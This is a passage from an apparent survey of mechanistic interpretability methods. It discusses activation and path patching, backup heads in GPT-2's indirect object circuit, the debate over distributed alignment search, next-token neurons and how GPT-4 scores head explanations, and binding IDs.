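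| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six results, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, p + 0.99\, t .$$

Here *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or reversed name signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. Ablating the S-inhibition heads could have shown only that the heads matter.

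Repeating a patch at successive layers can show when information leaves a position. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B count records scattered through a text of about 10,000 tokens. They created a corrupted input by replacing the records with ordinary text, then copied activations at the records' positions from the clean run into the corrupted one, and vice versa. At the first layer, this changed the error by 47–50% of the true count. After layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma, it changed the error by less than 5%, which suggests that later layers no longer depended on the information at those positions.

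The team also patched the position where the answer begins, copying its state between prompts with different counts. With the patch at the final layer, Qwen gave the other prompt's count in 95.8% of cases and Gemma in 100%. This is nearly inevitable, because the model computes the next token's logits from that state alone.

The same experiments show why reading information from an activation isn't enough to establish that the language model uses it. A linear model could use the activations at each record to predict how many records had come so far, explaining 91% of the variance in Qwen. But pushing the activation at the last record along the predictive direction did not reliably raise or lower the language model's answer.

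### Backup heads and self-repair

After finding three name movers, the GPT-2 team removed them all at once to check for others. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When the team repeated the path patching on the altered model, they found other heads now writing *Mary* to the output. They picked the eight strongest that did not belong to another class and called them backup name movers. Four of these attend and copy much as the name movers do, and the other four vary in what they do.

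Path patching and ablation gave very different results for the name movers. Path patching ranked them as the strongest contributors to the right answer because it holds all the other heads fixed. Ablation lets later heads respond, and here those heads compensated for most of the loss.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this takeover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they repeated the removal with the backups frozen at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The loss is therefore 0.28 if the backups can respond and about 0.85 if they can't, so ordinary ablation understated the name movers' role by a factor of three.

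Even 0.85 may be too low, because other heads adjust as well. When the name movers stop writing *Mary*, the two negative name movers attend to *Mary* less and so lower its logit less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to these two heads.

Such compensation occurs in more than one task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports ablations of single heads in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the kind of text it was trained on, and in models of other sizes and families. For many heads in later layers, the model compensated for the ablation on the tokens where the head contributes most directly. The compensation was incomplete, so ablating these heads still caused a small loss. It is unclear why models do this. The GPT-2 team suggested that the cause is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but did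 not test the idea.

Compensation also affects experiments that change heads without removing them. At Anthropic, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, tried to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating a name that appeared earlier in its prompt. They steered chosen heads by scaling a feature up or down inside those heads' QK circuits. They had to steer roughly 3–10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head starts. The freezing result supports this, though they left a detailed study for later.

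Backups are hard to find in an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated. Their method therefore ablates each candidate head *u* twice, with the main heads *S* present and with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present}),$$

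where *E* is the size of the change in the model's output. Given one of the known backups and one other head at random, this ranks the backup higher 94% of the time. The best score computed from the intact model does so 67% of the time.

To test whether removing any three important heads would activate the same backups, the team searched 5,000 random trios for the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. With those trios as *S*, the ranking did no better than chance. Removing heads also changes how the model rescales the residual stream, which can itself offset some of the loss and might explain the backups' growth. When the team held the scale fixed, the backups kept about 80% of that growth.

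Redundancy can hide the role of MLP layers too. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did not stop GPT-2 small from doing the indirect object task, but knocking out all of them did.

### Choices that change the result

Replacing a component's output with zero is arbitrary, since later layers may rely on the average output. The GPT-2 team therefore replaced each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. A name occurs twice in every original sentence, so an average over those sentences would still have carried information about the repetition.

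*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that two ablations of the same neurons can give very different results. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions barely changed it. The neurons' values were almost constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model therefore relied on a signal from these neurons that did not depend on which capital was correct.

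Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect, so the selected neurons passed the usual test. This control shows that the chosen components matter more than others, but not that they carry the relevant content. Patching in values from an unrelated input can help test that. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions such as which city is the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and copied in the values of 12 neurons from a question that asked only for the country. The answer changed from *Paris* to *France*. In Qwen3-1.7B, such patches reversed the model's preference in 10 of 11 questions, while patching random neurons never did. But values from unrelated questions also removed 85% of the preference for the right answer in the median case. Much of the patch's effect was therefore disruption, which could occur even if the neurons did not carry *France*.

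Some of a model's hundreds of heads will score highly on a given set of prompts by luck. If researchers test the heads on the same prompts they used to select them, they count that luck as evidence. In the counting study, Shan and colleagues chose heads on one set of random prompts and ablated them on another. Ablating the chosen heads changed the count by 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed it by 4.0% and 6.0%, so neither luck in the selection nor the depth of the heads explains the result.

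To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how well the circuit does the task alone. The GPT-2 team measured faithfulness by the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where *F* is the average logit difference, *M* is the full model and *C* is the circuit. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A small gap can mislead, because *F* is an average and errors in opposite directions cancel. The team also tried a simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers, and its gap was only 0.1. This is smaller than the fuller circuit's gap, even though the simpler circuit omits heads that clearly affect the output. Some of those heads raise the correct logit and others lower it, so omitting both kinds may have barely changed the average.

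For this reason, the team added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing any set of heads *K* from both should have the same effect, so that

$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

stays small. For random sets and for whole classes of heads, it did. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The simpler circuit failed on random sets and whole classes, and did about as badly in the worst case. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's normal behaviour and still respond very differently to damage.

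Other choices also affect the score. Andersen and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its value on the comparison input, and keep the smallest circuit that restores at least 75% of the model's performance. A higher cut-off could add more heads, and quite different circuits can reach the same score. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites earlier findings that a circuit can outscore the full model and that its score depends on the ablation method. A faithfulness percentage means little unless the reader knows what replaced the missing parts and how the researchers averaged the results.

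### Patching a single direction

A head or layer may carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation. With *h* for the activation in the current run, *h′* for its value in the other run and *v* for a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v .$$

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds *v* by training it until the patch changes the prediction in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) object in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can create a pathway the model does not normally use.

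Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The network therefore returns *x*, apparently through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected because the output ignores it, and the second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the direction that combines the first two units equally is patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds completely without changing the third unit, because it takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and feeds it into the dormant one.

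They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, in the MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They patched between sentences with *Mary* and *John* in opposite orders and measured what share of the logit difference disappeared. Patching along a learned direction in the layer removed 46.7%. Patching the whole layer gave −8%, so the model became slightly more confident in the right answer. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output, the figure dropped to 13.5%. The output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the layer's dimensions are disconnected from its output. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

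DAS can also find a direction that passes these checks. In the residual stream just after this layer, a learned direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, reversing the model's preference. The part of it that the name movers' queries can read removed 127.5%, and the whole state removed 123.6%. The learned direction was also close to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to.

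Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that even the third unit in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues accept as the real pathway, fails the check. In their calculation, removing the part of that unit's direction that the output weights ignore leaves only 20% of the effect. However, this result holds only if the shortened direction is not rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in practice, restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the suspect direction, so neither version of the check singles out that direction in this network.

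Second, Wu and colleagues regard the direction in the MLP layer as a failure to find anything, because it removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. This standard may be too strict for a circuit with many parts. In their own experiments, the best direction within any single head of layer 8 changed the choice in 0% of cases, although two of those heads are S-inhibition heads. Makelov and colleagues argue that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, because a few such components together would change it.

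A third criticism is that, in their factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce that answer. The criticism doesn't apply to their indirect object results, because they tested those directions on new names and sentence templates.

These points rest on a disagreement about what counts as the model's own computation. In the toy network, the output's change from 1 to 5 is the sum of contributions from three perpendicular directions: +4 from the third unit, +4 from the suspect direction, and −4 from the difference between the first two units. One can describe the network as copying its input once, or as copying it twice and subtracting it once. Wu and colleagues see the second description as a legitimate discovery about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that the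 choice is arbitrary in the toy case, but find it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating heads contains such a cancelling pair.

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to measure part of the problem. For a small change Δ in a state, the effect on the output is approximately $w \cdot \Delta$, where *w* is the gradient. If one splits Δ into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

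$$w \cdot \Delta = \sum_k w \cdot \Delta_k .$$

If the effects of removing each part of a layer approximately add up, one part can have a larger effect than the whole layer only if the other parts have the opposite effect. For example, if removing the learned direction in GPT-2's MLP layer reduces the logit difference by 46.7%, and removing the whole layer increases it by 8%, then removing the rest of the layer would increase it by about 55%.

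DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a task about film reviews, a direction trained this way at the last state before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole state instead, which removed most of the excess, both just before the output and deeper in the network. They recommend reporting the whole-state result next to any learned one, but don't think this comparison settles whether the excess is an illusion. The comparison also can't detect every case, because in the toy network patching the suspect direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

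## Look-ups that predict a word the context does not contain

Induction heads, retrieval heads and name movers all help a model repeat something from the text. But to complete *while baseball stadiums can come and* with *go*, the model has to take the word from its weights, because the text cues the word but does not contain it. According to Neo and colleagues, an attention head responds to the context and activates a next-token neuron, which promotes one particular token. Geva and colleagues identified neurons tied to particular tokens in 2022, and a study of the word *an* built on this in 2023.

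### A neuron for "an"

English uses *a* before consonant sounds and *an* before vowel sounds, and GPT-2 has to choose the article before it produces the noun. Miller and Neo (2023) studied this choice in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. They gave GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by *I climbed up the apple tree and picked*. The model assigned a 64% probability to *an*. When they changed *apple* to *lemon*, it predicted *a*.

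They then patched activations from the *apple* run into the *lemon* run. With *D* for the logit of *an* minus the logit of *a*, the share of the difference that a patch recovers is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}{D_{\text{apple}} - D_{\text{lemon}}} .$$

Patching the attention layers suggested that layer 26 brings information about *apple* to the last position. Among the MLP layers, 0 and 31 had the largest effects. Layer 0 matters for GPT-2's predictions in general, so Miller and Neo concentrated on layer 31 and patched its neurons one at a time. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference, slightly more than the 49% from patching the whole layer, so the layer's other neurons together added nothing useful on this prompt.

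Patching one prompt can't show what a neuron does on other text, so they also recorded its activity on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was *an*. When the neuron's activation was above 10, the top prediction was almost always *an*.

The neuron's output weights explain why. They have an unusually large dot product with the embedding of *an*, which Miller and Neo call the neuron's congruence with that token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so a neuron that writes a token's embedding into the residual stream raises that token's logit. If we ignore later layers and the final rescaling, neuron *i* adds

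$$a_i \,(w^{i}_{\text{out}} \cdot e^{t})$$

to the logit of token *t*, where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w^i_{\text{out}}$ its output weights and $e^t$ the token's embedding. Congruence is only the second factor. A less congruent neuron can contribute more if it is more active. It is also sensitive to scale, as a commenter on the post objected, since a network can often make a neuron's output weights shorter and compensate with longer input weights. Miller and Neo kept the dot product because it measures the effect on the logits, but agreed that the input weights matter too.

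High congruence doesn't guarantee that a neuron promotes only one word. A neuron found by searching for a close match to *though* also promoted *however*. Searching for pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's best match, by a wide margin on both sides, gave cleaner results. For the five best pairs, the neuron's activity closely tracked the prediction of its token.

What activates the *an* neuron remained unclear. The residual stream began to align with the neuron's input weights around layer 16, but no single layer stood out as responsible.

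### From a neuron back to the heads

Neo and colleagues took up this question for next-token neurons in general. Their procedure for GPT-2 Large has six steps:

1. **Choose the neurons.** Each neuron's congruence score is its largest dot product with any token in the vocabulary *V*:

$$s_i = \max_{t \in V} \; w^{i}_{\text{out}} \cdot e^{t} .$$

The team took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers (200 in total), because the best-matching neuron for a token is usually in a late layer. They considered only tokens that are whole words.

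2. **Find the contexts.** They ran 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a large collection of web text, books, code and academic papers, and kept the 20 on which each neuron reached its highest activation.

3. **Shorten the prompts.** They cut text from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation, and discarded any prompt still longer than 100 tokens. A news article about a new ballpark in Oakland shrank to the phrase about baseball stadiums.

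4. **Attribute the activation to heads.** For a head that writes $h$ and a neuron with input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ in the same layer or a later one, the head attribution score is

$$A = h \cdot w_{\text{in}} .$$

   A head counts as active on a prompt if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

5. **Explain the pattern.** They kept heads that were active on 25–75% of a neuron's prompts. GPT-4 received the active and inactive prompts as two groups and wrote an explanation of the difference.

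6. **Test the explanation.** They collected ten new high-activation prompts from a separate part of The Pile. GPT-4 saw only the explanation and one prompt at a time, and judged whether the head would be active.

Step 4 relies on the residual stream being the sum of earlier components' outputs. Apart from rescaling, the neuron's input is the dot product of $w_{\text{in}}$ with this sum, so each head's direct contribution is the dot product of $w_{\text{in}}$ with that head's output.

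The threshold is relative, however. If the scores were normally distributed, about 2.3% of heads, or roughly 16 of the 720 in GPT-2 Large, would pass it even on a prompt where no head contributed much. "Active" here describes only how much a head contributes to one neuron's activation, so a head can write a large vector in some other direction and still count as inactive.

### One word in several contexts

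One of the neurons promotes the word *as*. One head was active on *will be available as early as* and *would reach as high as*, but inactive on *other kinds of work, such as* and *whatever he wants so long as*. GPT-4 described the active phrases as giving an approximate time, a possible range, or a comparison of speed or level.

In some cases, different heads activate the same neuron in different contexts. A *number* neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large has one head for rankings and another for identification numbers. The team found similar pairings in smaller GPT-2 models and in Pythia:

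| Model | Word the neuron promotes | Context in which a head activates it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | *number* | Rankings, as in *peaked at number one* |
| GPT-2 Large | *number* | Identification, as in *passport number* |
| GPT-2 Medium | *day* | Future hopes, as in *it may one day* |
| GPT-2 Medium | *day* | The present, as in *in modern-day* |
| GPT-2 Small | *then* | Conditions in shell scripts, after *if* |
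| Pythia 160M | *about* | Gaps in knowledge, as in *very little is known about* |
| Pythia 1.4B | *at* | Risk, as in *lives are at stake* |

A good explanation lets GPT-4 sort phrases it has not seen. For one head that activates a *way* neuron, GPT-4 wrote that the head responds to *all the way* but not to idioms such as *think of it that way*. It then correctly classified three new prompts ending in *all the way* as active and five others, including *why things are the way*, as inactive.

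These labels describe a head's effect on one neuron. Head 519 activates the *number* neuron for rankings, and an illustration in the same paper shows it also activating the *as* neuron for approximate ranges. The head may detect something that rankings and ranges have in common, or it may respond to each separately.

The *as* example is also flawed evidence for this kind of look-up, because in *as early as* the word the model has to predict already occurs in the text. Both active phrases quoted above contain an earlier *as* and neither inactive phrase does, so a head that responded only to an earlier *as* would be active on the same phrases. Phrases like *as well as* could separate the two explanations, because they repeat *as* without giving a range. *Peaked at number one* is a better example, since *number* does not occur earlier in the text.

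Some of the heads almost certainly take part in copying. Neo and colleagues found a class of heads that were active only when the prompt repeated a phrase that the neuron's token had followed earlier. One prompt contained *How many minutes are there between*, and later *How many minutes are there*. Induction heads complete this same pattern, so a model can apparently repeat a word through a next-token neuron as well as by copying it directly.

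GPT-4 failed to explain these heads. It wrote that the active prompts were longer, had a more complex context or contained several ideas. The extra length was often a by-product of step 3, presumably because cutting the first occurrence of the phrase would have lowered the neuron's activation too far. Neo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 looks for words or meanings that the active prompts share, whereas here each prompt repeats a different phrase. The steps above don't exclude prompts that already contain the neuron's token. Separating those prompts from the rest would show how many of the heads help to predict words that are new to the text.

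### How well the explanations predict a head's activity

The head explanation score, which runs from 0 to 1, summarises GPT-4's performance on the ten new prompts. For GPT-2 Large, the mean score was 0.571 when GPT-4 wrote its explanations from 10 prompts per neuron, 0.575 with 20 and 0.565 with 30. The team chose 20, but such small differences give little reason to prefer any of the three.

As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with 20 random neurons from each of the last five layers. The mean fell only to 0.558.

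| Neurons | Mean explanation score | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, next-token | 0.575 | −0.132 |
| GPT-2 Large, random | 0.558 | +0.230 |
| GPT-2 Medium, next-token | 0.610 | +0.113 |
| GPT-2 Small, next-token | 0.650 | −0.132 |
| Pythia 1.4B, next-token | 0.574 | −0.098 |
| Pythia 160M, next-token | 0.621 | −0.038 |

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole shape of two distributions, gave a p-value of 3.2 × 10⁻¹² for the difference between GPT-2 Large's next-token neurons and the random ones. For the other four models, the p-values were between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8.6 × 10⁻⁷. These results show that the distributions differ, but GPT-2 Large's means differ by only 0.017. The test also assumes independent observations, but many of these heads share a neuron and its prompts, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence for a difference.

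The comparison is harder to interpret for the smaller models. Neo and colleagues report a random baseline only for GPT-2 Large, so a higher score in GPT-2 Small could reflect the model rather than the choice of neurons. They also took only the top 20 neurons per layer in these smaller models, from the last three or four layers. They cite negative skewness as further support, because it means that most of the scores lie towards the upper end. But GPT-2 Medium's skewness is positive, like that of the random neurons.

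Choosing next-token neurons improved the average explanation very little, since heads that feed random late-layer neurons were nearly as predictable. The good explanations may still be right. A mean over hundreds of heads can hide a minority with clear functions, and the *come and go* and *passport number* patterns are easy to recognise.

A high score also doesn't reliably identify the well-explained heads, because ten prompts are so few. If a head is active on five of them and GPT-4 guesses at random, GPT-4 will still get at least eight right about 5% of the time, so luck alone would make around five in a hundred such heads look well explained.

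### Two formulas for one score

Neo and colleagues describe the score as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. This average is called balanced accuracy. With TP and TN for the prompts that GPT-4 correctly labels active and inactive, FP for those it wrongly labels active, and FN for those it wrongly labels inactive, balanced accuracy is

$$B = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

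The formula they print is different:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP} + \frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right).$$

Its two terms are the precision and the negative predictive value, which measure how often GPT-4 is right when it answers "active" and when it answers "inactive". Balanced accuracy instead averages the share of the head's active prompts and the share of its inactive prompts that GPT-4 identifies correctly.

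Suppose a head is active on five of the ten prompts, and GPT-4 labels one of those five active and the other nine prompts inactive. Then TP is 1, FP is 0, FN is 4 and TN is 5. The printed formula gives (1 + 5/9)/2, or 0.78, while balanced accuracy gives (1/5 + 1)/2, or 0.60. The printed formula can therefore give a fairly high score to an explanation that misses four of the five active prompts.

The two are closely related. If *p* is the share of prompts on which the head is active, and *q* is the share that GPT-4 labels active, then

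$$E - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}\left(B - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

In the example, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, so the printed formula multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 2.8. The formula overstates GPT-4's success when GPT-4's answers are less evenly split than the head's activity, and understates it when they are more evenly split.

The printed formula is undefined if GPT-4 gives the same answer for all ten prompts, because one term then has a zero denominator. In that case, the team uses only the other term. If a head is inactive on seven prompts and GPT-4 answers "inactive" every time, the score is 0.7, although GPT-4 has not distinguished active from inactive prompts and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

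This rule also suggests that the team used the printed formula. They excluded heads whose ten test prompts were all active or all inactive, so both terms of balanced accuracy are always defined, and only the printed formula would still need the rule. Readers can't convert the means to balanced accuracy because the team doesn't report the four counts for each head. The team scored the random neurons the same way, so the comparison with them is safer than the comparison with 0.5, though GPT-4's answers may have been more lopsided for one group than for the other.

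Using balanced accuracy would not have solved every problem. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran two checks on 18 measures of this kind. In one, they randomly deleted half the labels of a correct concept, which should lower its score. The score from the printed formula, which they call inverse balanced accuracy, dropped noticeably for only 64% of units, so the formula can favour explanations that are too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones at random. Balanced accuracy dropped for only 54% of units, so it can favour explanations that are too broad.

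Most of these failures come from units that are rarely active, because the many correctly labelled inactive examples dominate the score. Neo and colleagues selected heads with mixed activity, which makes this less of a problem in their test. Five measures, including correlation and the F1 score, passed both checks. F1 does not count correctly labelled inactive examples, and would be 0.33 in the example above.

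### Whether the head acts through the neuron

The explanation score can't show that the head affects the model's prediction, so Neo and colleagues also ablated heads. They set one head's output to zero, reran the same prompts, and compared how much the probability of the neuron's token changed on active and inactive prompts. The probability fell more on active prompts. The distributions differed with p-values of 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ in GPT-2 Small, 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ in Medium and 2.09 × 10⁻²³ in Large.

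The effects were small compared with the original probabilities. A chart of the changes, with outliers cut off, runs only from about −0.06 to 0.06. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads respond to the same contexts, or that backup heads take over as they do in the indirect object task. Both explanations are plausible, but it is also plausible that each of these heads contributes little even in the intact model.

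The experiment also does not establish that the head helps to predict the token through the neuron. Setting a head to zero removes everything it writes, including any direct effect on the logits and any effect on other neurons, so the drop in probability shows only that the head helps to predict the token. The attribution score shows only that the head contributes to the neuron's activation. To test the connection, one could remove the head's contribution from the neuron's input alone and leave the rest of the model as it was, as path patching does for connections between heads. If the probability then fell about as much as in the full ablation, the head would be acting mainly through the neuron.

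The attribution score has the opposite gap because it leaves out indirect effects. A head may activate a middle-layer neuron that in turn activates the next-token neuron, but the dot product in step 4 does not include this effect.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that indirect routes matter a great deal in a newer version of the *a* or *an* problem. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as *Someone who handles financial records is*, where the natural continuation is *an accountant*. Neither word is in the prompt. They examined the MLP layers with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from a small number of active features.

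At the last position of the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model already had active features for *accountant*. Setting such features to zero made *an* less likely on prompts the model had answered correctly. Multiplying them by five made *an* much more likely on prompts the models had answered incorrectly. The same changes barely affected prompts where the correct answer was *a*, which fits with *a* being the models' default. It is the more common article, and the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose it.

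Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that the *accountant* features could only affect the output directly. The effects were much weaker, and amplifying the features now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the influence therefore passed through intermediate features that promote *a* or *an*. They studied features rather than heads, and in a different family of models. But in a model that works this way, a head that supplies the information about financial records could be essential to predicting *an* and still have a low attribution score for an *an* neuron.

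The choice of prompts further limits what the explanations mean. Every prompt is among the 20 out of 10,000 that activate the neuron most, so an explanation can only describe how a head's contribution varies among texts that already activate the neuron strongly. When the neuron activates little or not at all, the head may respond to the same phrase or to quite different ones. The ten test prompts can't reveal this because Neo and colleagues chose them in the same way. They acknowledge the restriction and leave the rest of the range to future work. Miller and Neo tested the *an* neuron on 10 million tokens, which shows that covering the full range is feasible, at least for the neuron's own activity.

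For each of the 50 neuron–head pairs that the team checked, the prompts came from at least two of The Pile's component data sets, and most often from four. This variety somewhat reduces the risk that a pattern is specific to one type of text, which is one form of the interpretability illusion.

Second, step 5 keeps only heads that are active on between a quarter and three-quarters of a neuron's prompts, because GPT-4 needs examples of both active and inactive prompts. This filter removes heads that activate the neuron in nearly every context and heads that respond only to a rare one. The study can therefore show that context-specific heads exist, but not how common they are or what share of a next-token neuron's activation they supply.

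### Finding context-sensitive neurons from the weights

Working forward from the weights avoids having to choose prompts in this way. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) uses this approach in the first layer of GPT-2 Small to look for neurons that respond to properties of a whole passage, such as its topic or dialect. At that layer, the residual stream holds only the token and its position, so a head's matrices can still be read as a table of words.

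Gibson used six heads that spread their attention widely over the preceding text. For such a head, the attention weight on position *i* is approximately

$$a_i \approx \frac{\pi_i \, c(x_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j \, c(x_j)} ,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the weight that position *i* would get if all the tokens were identical, and $c(x_i)$ is a factor that depends on the token there. On a typical text, this approximation moved about 5% of the attention to different positions.

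The denominator normally ties every weight to the whole text. But it is an average over many tokens, so for a head with broad attention it changes little from one text to another. Gibson measured it once for each head, on a single calibration text, and then treated it as a constant. The six heads' combined input to a neuron becomes a simple sum:

$$\text{input to neuron } n \approx \sum_i \pi_i \, r_n(x_i) .$$

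Here $r_n(t)$ is a fixed number for each token *t*, calculated from the weights. To see which contexts activate a neuron, one lists the tokens with the highest and lowest values of $r_n(t)$. Gibson kept the neurons for which at least 20 tokens had a large value, and set the cut-off for "large" so that at least 100 neurons passed.

Neuron 704 has its highest values for tokens such as *favour*, *Labour*, *centre* and *BBC*, and its lowest for *favor*, *color*, *Center* and *Texas*. It distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons whose context never appeared in that text. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code.

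Gibson then compared the approximation with the real input from the six heads on 1,000 random web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. The current token was always *the*, because the calculation assumes a fixed current token. The approximation is worse for texts with unusual numbers of common function words, because these change the denominator. For example, it systematically underestimates the input to the religion neuron when the text is the Bible.

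This is much stronger validation than GPT-4's explanations received, though it supports a narrower claim. The correlation shows that the token values predict what the heads send to a neuron, but it doesn't show what the neuron does with this input. A neuron that detects Commonwealth spelling could help the model write *colour* many layers later, but Gibson did not trace any effect on the output. Neo and colleagues worked at the other end of the network, where they could identify the word a neuron promotes but had to infer the context from examples. None of these studies followed a first-layer context neuron through to a next-token neuron.

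The method is hard to extend to later layers, where a head's matrices no longer work as a table of words. Gibson's calculation also relies on GPT-2 encoding position by adding a vector to each token's embedding. Many newer models rotate queries and keys instead, so a head could favour different tokens at different distances.

Other methods analyze the weights of later layers, though they cover only part of a look-up. *MAPS*, which the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) discusses alongside Neo and colleagues' approach, converts a head's matrices into a map from tokens to tokens. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) similarly relate neurons to tokens. They compute a neuron's dot product with every token, as in the congruence score, but measure how sharply the few largest values stand out from the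 rest. Unlike congruence, this measure, called kurtosis, does not change if the weights are scaled up or down.

Neurons that researchers had already linked to a single concept tended to have high kurtosis. In Llama 2 7B, the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. Since most neurons mix several concepts, Avrahamy and colleagues search near each neuron for directions with higher kurtosis and describe each direction separately. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of these descriptions passed a test in which new texts matching the description had to activate the neuron more than other texts did. The best figure for descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features was 49%.

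They also point to a difference in architecture that affects Neo and colleagues' attribution score. A neuron in GPT-2 has one set of input weights. In models such as Llama and Gemma it has two, and its activation is a product:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x) ,$$

where σ is a nonlinear function. A head can raise or lower either factor, and the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other. A single dot product therefore no longer gives the head's share of the neuron's input, and anyone who applies the method to these models would need a different measure in step 4.

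## Look-ups that follow a reference to an earlier item

To answer *Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?*, a model has to link each name to the right food and then use the food to find the name. Researchers call this the binding problem.

An induction head doesn't find the name, because at the second *pie* it would attend to the full stop after the first. A head also can't find the name by looking for *pie* at the position of *Ann*. Attention runs only backwards, so the residual stream at *Ann* can't contain anything about a food that comes later. The model needs some reference that connects the two positions.

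### Binding IDs

According to the review in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the first account of such a reference. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches the same tag, a binding ID, to both members of a pair, whatever those members are. In their main task, the text states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. *Bob* and *Thailand* share one tag, and *Alice* and *France* share another. To answer, the model finds the country with the same tag as Bob and recalls its capital from the weights.

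Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that the model simply adds the tag to the content. For a name *e* and a country *a* in pair *k*, the activations are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where *f* represents the word and *b* the tag. The name's tag and the country's tag are different vectors that the model treats as belonging together.

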